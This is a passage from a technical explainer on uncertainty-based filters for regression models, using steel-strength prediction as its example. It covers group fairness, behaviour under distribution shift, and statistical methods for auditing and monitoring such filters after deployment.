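They explain the mechanism with an artificial example. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is their sum plus noise. For the majority, 90% of cases, the noise variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂. For the minority it is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so the inputs that make the majority's targets noisy make the minority's targets quiet. The filter isn't told which group a case belongs to, so its best estimate of the variance is the average over both groups:

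0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂ + 0.015

This mostly follows the majority. The filter therefore prefers cases with low X₂, which are the minority's noisiest. Working out the averages for a filter that accepts half of all cases gives these mean squared errors:

| | Majority | Minority | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Score from X₁ and X₂ | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Score from X₁ only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

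The predictions are the same in every row and are as good as they can be for both groups, so the harm comes entirely from how the scores rank them. A score based on X₁ alone helps both groups equally, but the average error is higher.

The example also shows what can happen when the relation between input and target changes. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so if the minority's share grew from 10% to 100%, the distribution of scores would stay the same. But the error on accepted predictions would be 0.140, higher than the 0.125 without a filter.

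Shah and colleagues propose that no group's error should rise as the filter rejects more cases. They prove that this holds if the model computes its prediction and score from features such that cases with the same features have the same average target and the same variance in both groups. The score is then the correct variance for each group. Loosening the threshold adds only cases with a higher variance than those already accepted, so it cannot lower any group's error.

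To find such features, the method trains a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. It adds a penalty to the loss when a group's own predictor fits that group's cases better than the predictor of a randomly chosen group does. The method needs group labels during training but not in deployment.

On the medical-cost data, the penalty reduced the error for men, averaged over all shares of cases answered, by 31% with one type of network and 62% with another. The test set contained only about 68 men, so the results for low shares are based on very few men. On data about crime in US communities, the penalty reduced the error for communities where at least 20% of residents were Black by about 15% with both types of network. But the overall error rose by 5% with one type and 16% with the other, and with the more accurate network the error for these communities was still more than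 six times the error for the rest.

### Does the order survive when the scale fails?

Supporters of the ranking view can reply that most of these failures concern the size of the intervals, and that the order of the scores often still holds. Some of the best evidence for this comes from machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them.

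For example, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, mentioned earlier, tested ensembles trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements. On higher-energy arrangements, the more accurate ensembles' Spearman correlation between uncertainty and squared error rose from 0.46 to 0.64, because the errors were larger and easier to rank, but their calibration error also rose, from 0.43 to 2.97. If the stated uncertainties were all too small by the same factor, a calibration error of 2.97 would mean that typical errors were about twice as large as stated.

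Recalibration on familiar arrangements raised the calibration error on the new ones to 8.11. The correction was a step function that stays flat beyond the largest uncertainty in the calibration data, so it couldn't produce the larger values the new arrangements required. The order of the uncertainties hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.63. On entirely new molecules, by contrast, both the order and the scale held up well before recalibration. The study excluded about 15 of every 5,000 high-energy arrangements because their atoms were closer together than in any training or validation example. Predictions for these were very poor, but a user could exclude such cases too, since the rule uses only the positions of the atoms.

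A learned correction to the uncertainty ranking can also transfer to new data. Ho and colleagues fitted their variable scaling factor on catalyst surfaces without platinum, then applied it to surfaces that contained platinum. The correlation between uncertainty and force error rose from 0.35 to 0.68, about the same as on the surfaces without platinum. However, the underlying model had been trained on a broad collection of materials that probably included platinum.

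*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports a still higher Spearman correlation, 0.87, between disagreement among several different models and their force errors on OMat24's varied materials. The uncertainties ranged over nearly five powers of ten, which makes errors much easier to rank. The result is good evidence that disagreement can identify disastrous predictions in a very mixed collection, but weaker evidence that it can help choose among similar steels.

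The scale of the uncertainties can also stay accurate when the data change. In *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), two of the four methods compared, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian method called IVON, gave well-calibrated uncertainties both inside and outside the training distribution. For forces, though, all four methods gave uncertainties that were too large.

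Even if the scores still rank the predictions perfectly by uncertainty, a filter with a fixed threshold can let through many more large errors. In the earlier example, the steels had log-normal standard deviations with a median of 15 MPa, and the filter flagged the most uncertain tenth. About 2.4% of the accepted predictions were off by more than 40 MPa. If every true standard deviation doubles but the scores stay the same, the filter still flags the most uncertain tenth, but about 18% of the accepted predictions are off by more than 40 MPa.

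If the scores double too, the filter flags 54% of the steels, and about 6% of the accepted predictions have large errors. That is much safer, but a laboratory with room to test one steel in ten can't test more than half of them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice, notes that keeping to an intended abstention rate is difficult when the data change.

A filter also helps little when most predictions are wrong. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), strong noise, blur and loss of resolution cut the overlap between predicted and true regions in medical images from 0.76 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect. The uncertainty scores still separated wrong pixels from right ones better than chance (0.66, down from 0.77, where 0.5 is chance), but referring the uncertain pixels to a person reduced the error only a little. The formula for the smallest share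 a filter must reject shows why. If 80% of predictions have large errors and at most 5% of the accepted ones may have them, even a perfect filter has to reject at least 79% of all predictions.

In other tests the order itself got worse. Rabanser measured how far classifiers that can reject cases fell short of ordering them perfectly. The test data included artificially corrupted photographs and tissue images from a different hospital. The gap widened as the data shifted further, so rejecting uncertain cases became less effective at leaving the easy ones.

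Medical regression gives similar reason for caution. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten methods on eight image datasets, four of them medical. One task was to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle. The models were trained on images of hearts at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and tested on images taken just before a contraction. For the five methods that gave a prediction for every image, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true volumes contained only 60% to 80%.

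Gustafsson and colleagues also tried filters that used the network's internal features to reject unfamiliar images, with a threshold that would reject 5% of familiar ones. These filters did well compared with the other methods, but in many cases the intervals they accepted still contained too few true values. The study measured interval coverage, so its results don't directly show how well the filters removed large errors.

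The clearest evidence against relying on uncertainty when the data change comes from a study of carbon. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks, built in four different ways, on diamond, graphite and graphene. They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. For graphite and graphene, the predictions were good near the normal spacing, but under large strains the uncertainty often grew more slowly than the errors.

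For diamond, most of the true energies lay outside the stated uncertainty. As the crystal stretched, its true energy rose while the predicted energy levelled off, and the networks still gave similar predictions. Kurniawan and colleagues found across their tests that uncertainty often stopped growing, or shrank, as the errors increased. A filter that relies on these uncertainties can accept the worst predictions before better ones.

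An ensemble's spread measures only how much its members differ, so it can't reveal an error they all share. Networks with the same design and training data can easily extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The training data included more than 700 arrangements of diamond, but hardly any resembled the ones in the stretching test. On ordinary held-out data, all four kinds of ensemble had small errors and broadly similar uncertainties, which gave no sign of the failure on diamond.

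## How to test the filter in deployment

Like the carbon ensembles, a filter for steel predictions can pass its early tests and then fail on unfamiliar cases, so the laboratory also has to test it on the steels it meets in use. Few of those will have a measured strength, because the model exists to avoid measuring them, and much of the work lies in choosing which ones to measure. The test has five stages:

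1. Before launch, fix the tolerance, the threshold and the results that would count as success.
2. Test the filter on stored data, split in the way that new cases will differ from old ones.
3. Run the filter silently beside current practice.
4. Measure random samples of both the flagged and the accepted cases.
5. After launch, keep measuring, with bounds that allow for repeated checks.

### Decisions before launch

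Anyone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the errors can make a poor filter look good. With a tolerance of 40 MPa, a threshold of 30 catches two of the three large errors among the ten steels in the earlier example. Raising the tolerance to 55 MPa leaves only steel 10 with a large error, which the same filter catches. Before measuring any errors, the laboratory should therefore write down the tolerance, the threshold, the number of cases it will measure and the result that would make it withdraw the filter. The threshold can come from the earlier certification procedure.

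The plan should also compare the filter with random flagging and with a simple rule, such as flagging the steels with the highest predicted strengths. Flagging 10% of predictions at random catches 10% of the large errors on average, so catching 15% is a weak result for a filter that flags the same number.

The stored data should be split by whatever will be new in deployment. If the model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's records should stay on one side of the split. If it will be used at new sites, the test set should hold out whole sites, and if it will be used next year, the test set should hold out the latest dates. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting calibration data the same way, because of the problem they found with the jet engines.

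The number of held-out units then matters more than the number of rows. Suppose the laboratory holds out 1,000 steels from five mills and the filter works at all five. If the five are a random sample of mills, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the filter fails at fewer than 45% of mills. If the filter failed at 45% of mills, it would still work at all five sampled mills about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

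### A silent run

In a silent run, the filter scores every new prediction and flags the uncertain ones, but nobody sees the flags. Current practice continues, whether that means testing every steel or relying on a metallurgist's judgement. The system records the inputs, prediction, score, threshold, model version and date for every case, including the flagged ones.

The main advantage of a silent run is that the flags can't affect the outcomes. Once the filter is live, a flag may change how people handle a steel and therefore what they later measure. A silent run also takes little extra work if the laboratory already tests every steel, because those tests provide the true values. If it doesn't, the run needs the sampling described below.

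The run should cover the conditions likely to cause trouble. The air-quality sensor, for example, went wrong only when winter came. That sensor was deployed in the field, but Lawal and colleagues applied the uncertainty methods to its recorded data afterwards, so their study does not replace a trial in which people use a filter's flags.

### What the laboratory can watch without true values

Three things can be monitored immediately, without new measurements: the share of predictions the filter flags, the distribution of the scores, and the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the filter flagged 10% of steels in testing and now processes 500 a week. If the steels are independent and nothing has changed, the weekly share should fall between about 7.4% and 12.6% in 95% of weeks. A week with 20% flagged means something has changed. The new steels may be unfamiliar, or someone may have entered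 the carbon content in the wrong units. Monitoring is worthwhile even if it only catches data-entry errors like this.

Inputs, predictions and uncertainty scores alone can't show whether the flagged predictions have large errors. Suppose 570 of 10,000 predictions have large errors and the filter flags 1,000. In one case, the flagged predictions include 300 of the large errors. In another, they include only 57, the number expected from random flagging. The inputs, predictions and scores can be identical in both cases because the true values aren't used to compute the predictions or scores, so any statistic based only on these quantities would be identical too.

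*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 thesis, notes that tests for changes in the inputs are independent of the model's performance and can also raise alarms when the model is working as well as before. The thesis instead monitors regression models by their estimated uncertainty, and reports that this detects deterioration better than earlier methods. But a monitor built on uncertainty is a poor check of whether the uncertainty scores still work, because it relies on them.

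### Estimates of error from unlabelled data

Some methods also estimate the size of the errors without new measurements. NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, describes one for regression called direct loss estimation. It trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, as Boruah did for steel, with the first model's prediction as an extra input. The average of the second model's outputs on new cases is the estimated error.

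The documentation includes an artificial example in which the noise grows with the input x. For cases with x below 0.5, the average error was 0.201 and the estimate was 0.203. For cases above 0.5, the average error was 0.610 and the estimate was 0.598. These are close, but the example checks both models on the cases they were trained on, so it illustrates the idea without testing it on new data.

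According to NannyML, the method assumes that the relation between inputs and target does not change, that new cases do not come from regions absent from the earlier data, and that the size of the errors depends on the inputs. A laboratory worried about a new mill has reason to doubt the first two assumptions.

The method is also circular as a test of a filter. If the laboratory uses the same error predictor to flag steels and then to estimate their errors, the flagged steels will always have higher estimated errors than the accepted ones, even if the predictor's outputs are random numbers. Using a separate predictor to estimate the errors solves only part of the problem, because both predictors learn from the same old errors and can fail on the same steels.

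Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, make weaker demands on the error predictor. They don't need accurate sizes, only a cut-off that separates most large errors from most small ones. Their monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off, which is a flagged share. It converts that into a minimum rate of large errors:

share with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged with small errors

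The last term cannot be observed in deployment, so the test uses its value on older, measured data instead and subtracts margins for sampling error. This substitution assumes that flagged cases with small errors do not become more common.

Suppose that at launch the filter flagged 10% of predictions, of which 3 percentage points had large errors and 7 had small ones. Later it flags 20%. Ignoring the margins, the method gives an estimate that at least 20 − 7 = 13% of predictions have large errors. But if 30% of flagged predictions still have large errors, as at launch, then only 6% of all predictions are flagged and have large errors. If the additional steels are unfamiliar but easy to predict, that share is still 3%. The method gives 13% only by assuming that every additional flag marks a large error, which is what the laboratory is trying to find out.

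Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption won't always hold exactly, and they tested how badly it fails. They removed most of the training cases on one side of a feature's median, or from one category, and gradually brought them back in simulated use. The error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, cases with small errors almost always made up less than 25% of those flagged, though the share sometimes reached 40%. Over four data sets, two of them for regression, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false.

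Two features of the test made the task easier. The researchers removed examples only from the training data, so the error predictor had probably seen the hard cases before they became common. The method also sets its own threshold for a large error, anywhere from the median upwards, to make the separation work, which an engineer with a fixed tolerance of 40 MPa could not do. When the task was to classify people's incomes using census data from different US states and years, the monitor detected only 48% of the harmful changes, although just 2% of its alarms were false.

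Developers of label-free methods still need true values to check them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used labelled samples from each deployment setting to measure how far its estimates were from the true error rates. It averaged the discrepancies separately within bands of true error rate, because a plain average can hide bad estimates in the few settings where the detector performs poorly. A laboratory that adopts such an estimate should likewise check it in a month when its model performs poorly.

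### An audit of both groups

To test the filter, the laboratory has to measure some steels with flagged predictions and some with accepted ones. If it measures only the flagged steels, it learns how often a flag is justified but not how many large errors the filter missed. Measuring only the accepted steels shows how often accepted predictions have large errors, but not whether flagged predictions have them more often.

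Suppose the filter has processed 10,000 predictions and flagged 1,000. The laboratory picks 200 flagged and 400 accepted cases at random and measures them:

| | Predictions | Measured | Large errors found | Rate | Estimated large errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 300 |
| Accepted | 9,000 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 270 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 72 | 5.7% | 570 |

Each measured flagged case represents 5 predictions, and each measured accepted case represents 22.5. The 60 large errors found among the measured flagged cases therefore represent about 60 × 5 = 300 large errors, and the 12 found among the measured accepted cases represent about 12 × 22.5 = 270. The filter catches about 300 of the 570, or 53%. Random flagging would catch about 57 of the 570, or 10%.

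Without the weights, the audit would overestimate both the rate of large errors and the share of them that the filter catches, because flagged cases are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The laboratory found 72 large errors in 600 measurements, so the estimated overall rate would be 12% instead of 5.7%. The filter flagged 60 of those 72, so it would appear to catch 83% of large errors. *Active Testing* (2021) warns of the same bias when people measure only the cases a model is least certain about.

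The audit shows that the filter is clearly better than random flagging, but the estimate that it catches 53% of large errors is imprecise. A 95% interval for the large-error rate among the 9,000 accepted predictions runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or from 155 to 465 large errors. If the flagged group contains exactly 300, the filter catches between 39% and 66% of all large errors. Allowing for uncertainty about that count widens the range only slightly, to about 38–67%, so the laboratory can't tell whether the filter catches more than half of the large errors.

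Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 12 large errors in the accepted sample, so extra measurements of accepted steels help most. If the laboratory measures every flagged steel after launch anyway, it can use all 600 audit measurements on accepted steels. If 3% of those have large errors, the range narrows to about 41–64%.

The laboratory can use the same measurements to test other filters. To evaluate a rule that flags the 1,000 highest predicted strengths, it adds up the weights of the large errors the rule would have flagged. If the rule would have flagged 30 of the 60 large errors with weight 5 and 4 of the 12 with weight 22.5, it catches about 30 × 5 + 4 × 22.5 = 240 large errors, or 42% of the estimated total. With the same weights, the laboratory can draw a removal curve for the new steels and compare it with the probabilistic reference described earlier.

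### How many accepted cases to measure

Finding no large errors is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n measurements is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the laboratory needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

The test therefore needs a minimum of about 300 accepted cases if none has a large error, or about 470 if one does.

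A sample of 300 is often too small to prove the claim, even when it is true. If the true rate of large errors is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is only 22%. The laboratory should therefore plan for a larger sample or accept a weaker claim.

These numbers apply separately to each group the laboratory wants to make a claim about. If the 400 accepted steels include 40 from a new mill and none of those 40 has a large error, the rate of large errors at that mill could still be as high as 7%. As with the earlier bounds, specimens from the same furnace batch provide less evidence than independent ones.

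### Choosing which cases to measure

The laboratory can sometimes learn more from the same number of measurements by sampling more heavily where it expects large errors. Suppose the 3,000 accepted steels closest to the threshold have a large-error rate of 7% and the other 6,000 have a rate of 1%, for the same total of 270 large errors as before. If the laboratory takes 225 of its 400 measurements from the first group and 175 from the second, and weights each group's error rate by the group's size, the estimate is as precise as one from about 510 evenly spread measurements.

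That gain depends on accurate scores. If the large-error rate were 1% for steels near the threshold and 4% for the others, the same plan would have a standard error of about 91 large errors, compared with 77 for even sampling. Bad scores make the audit less precise, but the weights still keep its estimate correct on average.

Active testing takes this idea further by choosing cases one at a time. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build on an estimator that multiplies each measured loss by a weight. With N cases and M planned measurements, the weight for the m-th measurement is

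V = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)Q) − 1)

Here Q is the probability that the method would choose that case from those still unmeasured. If every remaining case is equally likely to be chosen, Q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A case that was unlikely to be chosen gets a higher weight because it represents more unmeasured cases. Every case must have some chance of being chosen, so the method mixes in a small amount of uniform sampling.

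Their addition is to use a second model's predictions to reduce the variation. For every steel, they compute the loss that the first model would have if the second model's prediction were the truth. They subtract a multiple λ of this stand-in loss, after centring it so that its average over all the steels is zero:

adjusted loss = loss − λ × (stand-in loss − average stand-in loss)

The subtracted terms average to zero, so a fixed λ leaves the expected estimate unchanged. With the ideal λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the variance, about as much as doubling the number of measurements would.

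Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four regression data sets, with 500 measurements and 1,000 repetitions for each. It estimated the model's average squared error more accurately than random sampling and two earlier methods, except in some cases with very few measurements. But on two image-classification tasks, the earlier weighted method did worse than random sampling. The researchers think it predicted poorly where the losses would be high, as in the steel example with the misleading scores.

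To test a filter, the laboratory can apply the method separately to flagged and accepted cases, with a loss of 1 for an error above 40 MPa and 0 otherwise. But the method's confidence intervals rely on large samples. When the laboratory finds only a dozen large errors in an audit, a simple random sample with an exact binomial interval is easier to defend.

### Missing predictions, altered outcomes and late results

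Extra measurements won't fix some problems that can arise in the audit. For example, the original prediction for a flagged steel may no longer exist, because some systems show a reviewer "no prediction available" and store only the value the reviewer enters. If the laboratory later measures the steel's strength, it has no original prediction to compare the measurement with.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats withheld predictions as missing data. It shows that if a system always withholds its prediction for certain inputs, nobody outside it can determine how good those predictions would have been, because the visible record would be the same whether they were perfect or useless. The analysis is for classifiers, but the paper notes that the setup also applies to regression.

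A laboratory that runs its own model can avoid the problem by logging every prediction, even if nobody sees the flagged ones at the time. A laboratory that uses a supplier's system needs the supplier to reveal a random sample of the withheld predictions. If the supplier reveals one in ten, each revealed prediction counts ten times in the estimate. Choe and colleagues combine such weights with a model of the missing scores, which makes the estimate more precise. They argue that in safety-critical uses, policy may have to require a system to reveal some withheld predictions.

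The referral may also change the outcome. A metallurgist who sees a flag might order another heat treatment, which raises the steel's strength by 60 MPa. The later measurement then makes an accurate prediction look wrong and the flag look justified. The same happens when a doctor treats a flagged patient before the predicted outcome occurs. Where possible, the laboratory should take the measurement before anyone acts on the flag, and the person who takes it shouldn't know the prediction. Where that is impossible, the silent run may be the only evidence unaffected by the flags.

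Measurements that arrive late cause a third problem. Strong steels may survive more load cycles and take longer to test, so the first results contain too many weak ones. Suppose the audit includes 400 accepted steels, of which 380 have results, with 12 large errors, and 20 are still being tested. The rate of large errors for the full sample will be between 3% (12/400) and 8% (32/400). The laboratory should report that range or wait, because if it dropped the unfinished tests, it would be assuming that they resemble the finished ones.

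The laboratory can use the audit results to retune the filter, but it then needs a new sample to test the retuned filter. If 4 of the 12 accepted large errors have scores just below the threshold, lowering the threshold slightly would flag them and cut the apparent rate of large errors among accepted predictions by about a third. Some of that improvement comes from fitting the threshold to those four steels and will not carry over to the next batch.

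### Bounds for repeated checks

The laboratory has to keep checking the filter after launch, and repeated checks raise the same problem as trying several thresholds. Suppose it uses an independent sample each month to compute a 95% upper bound on the accepted rate, and the true rate is just above the limit all year. The chance that at least one of the 12 bounds is wrongly below the limit can reach 46%.

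Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a bound that allows for this. At each check, the system takes a random sample from a recent window of cases, waits for the true values, and adds a margin to the observed rate. For n measurements at check number t, the margin is

√(ln(π²n² / (6δₜ)) / (2n)), with δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

Here δ is the total allowed chance of ever being wrong. Each check gets a smaller part of δ than the last, and the parts add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The n² inside the logarithm comes from dividing each check's part again, in the same way, over sample sizes. This second division lets the laboratory look at results as they arrive and decide whether to measure more, without losing the guarantee.

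This freedom makes the bound very loose. With δ = 5% and 400 measurements, the margin is 14 percentage points at the first check and 16 at the twelfth, so an observed rate of 3% gives upper bounds of 17% and 19%. To bring the first bound below 5%, the laboratory would need about 31,000 measurements.

If the laboratory fixes the number of measurements and checks in advance, it can use exact binomial bounds instead. These are the upper bounds for 12 large errors among 400 accepted cases:

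| Method | Upper bound on the accepted rate |
|---|---:|
| Exact, one check only | 4.8% |
| Exact, any of 12 planned checks | 6.0% |
| Exact, twelfth check in an open-ended series | 7.3% |
| Lamaakal and colleagues, first check | 17% |
| Lamaakal and colleagues, twelfth check | 19% |

The second row is usually the right choice for a laboratory with monthly audits. If 30 of 1,000 measurements in a month had large errors, that bound would be about 4.7%, within a 5% limit.

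Lamaakal and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the rate of large errors among accepted cases. They divide an upper bound on the share of all cases that are accepted and have large errors by a lower bound on the share that are accepted. A laboratory knows which cases the filter accepted, so it can do better by sampling directly from them, without having to estimate their share.

If the cases were chosen at random, the bound remains valid when results arrive late, but it describes an earlier period. If fatigue tests take six weeks, this month's bound applies to steels from at least six weeks ago. The laboratory needs a temporary rule for more recent steels, such as referring more of them when the flagged share jumps.

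Their full system stops accepting predictions when the bound exceeds the limit, then returns to an earlier model or retrains. They tested it by replaying image-classification data in which conditions changed over time, with a 20% limit on the error rate. On tissue images from a series of hospitals, the error rate exceeded the limit at 46 time steps with alarms alone, 14 with a confidence filter alone, 7 with the system's interventions but no bound, and none when the bound was added. This is evidence that a confidence filter needs regular checks against true values. But the main results don't include the share of cases the system answered, so some of the improvement may have come from answering less often. Also, a margin that is tolerable with a 20% limit would be unusable with a 5% limit.

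### Permission to continue and evidence of harm

A laboratory can require proof that the filter is still safe and stop using it whenever the upper bound on the rate of large errors is above the limit. Or it can require proof of harm and stop only when the lower bound is above the limit. If the limit is 5% and 12 of 400 cases have large errors, the upper bound, adjusted for 12 checks, is 6.0%, so the first policy would stop the filter. The second would let it continue, because the lower bound is below the observed rate of 3%.

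Amoukou and colleagues built their monitor on a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which is of the second kind and uses true values. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since launch exceeds an upper bound on the earlier error plus a tolerance. It controls false alarms for any kind of change in the data, but it reacts slowly because it averages over the whole period since launch. If the accepted rate is 3% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 20 weeks to reach 5%, even if every case is measured. An average over a recent window reacts faster but uses fewer measurements.

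The first policy is safer where a large error can injure someone, but it causes unnecessary stoppages. The second suits uses where a person would notice most large errors anyway.

### Updating intervals and thresholds as results arrive

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a system can adjust after every measurement. Suppose it states intervals of ±q × score and wants at most a share α of them to miss. After each result, it can update the multiplier by

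q_new = q + η(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the interval missed the measured value and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 10%, η = 0.1 and q = 1.45, a miss raises q to 1.54 and a hit lowers it to 1.44. Adding up the updates over T results gives

average miss rate − α = (final q − starting q) / (ηT)

If the ratio of error to score has an upper limit, q stays within a fixed range, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. This result requires no assumption about how the data change.

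Like any single scaling factor, though, q doesn't change the order of the steels, so the rule helps only a filter that flags intervals wider than some limit. With such a filter, a series of misses widens the intervals and causes more flags. The updates also need results from a random sample of all cases. If only flagged steels are measured, q adapts to them, and the intervals for accepted steels may be wrong.

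Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, update the threshold itself. Their system answers questions with a language model, and users respond only with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In terms of steel, the method works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds and give each the same weight.
2. For each new steel, pick a threshold at random in proportion to the weights, and accept or flag the prediction.
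3. If the system accepted it, find out whether the error was large.
4. Reduce the weights of the thresholds that would have done badly.

One result can update many thresholds. If the system accepts a steel with a score of 18 and the error is large, every threshold of 18 or more would have led to the same mistake. If it flags the steel, every threshold below 18 would have led it to do the same. With a 5% limit and the setting the theory suggests for 10,000 cases, a threshold gets a penalty of 0.99 for accepting a large error, 0.06 for flagging a case, and none for accepting a small error.

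Lee and colleagues prove that the number of large errors in excess of the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases, even if the data change in the worst possible way. The rate therefore approaches the limit in the long run, but the bound is loose at first. If the system accepts 9,000 of 10,000 cases, a 5% limit allows 450 large errors. One term of the bound allows another 90, and a second term allows more. The guarantee applies to the period as a whole, not to each month, so a very bad month can follow several good ones.

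The researchers tested the method only on question answering and dialogue, where feedback comes straight after each answer. A fatigue test takes much longer, so the system will have chosen thresholds for many more steels by the time the result arrives. Automatic updates also replace the threshold that the laboratory audited, so the log has to record which threshold applied to each steel, and the random audit has to continue.

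### Measures and the true values they need

| Measure | Question it answers | True values needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, and drift in scores or inputs | Have the incoming cases or the data entry changed? | None |
| Error estimated by a second model | How large would the errors be if the old relation still held? | Past ones for training, and some new ones to check it |
| Rate of large errors among flagged cases | How often is a flag justified? | A random sample of flagged cases |
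| Rate of large errors among accepted cases | How safe are the predictions that people use? | A random sample of accepted cases, at least 300 to claim a rate below 1% |
| Share of large errors caught | How much does the filter miss, and does it beat random flagging? | Random samples of both groups, weighted |
| Weighted removal curve | Do the scores still rank the errors? | Random samples of both groups, weighted |
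| Upper bound for repeated checks | Is the accepted rate still within its limit? | A new random sample of accepted cases at each check |
| Running interval coverage | Are the intervals still wide enough on average? | A steady supply from a random sample of all cases |
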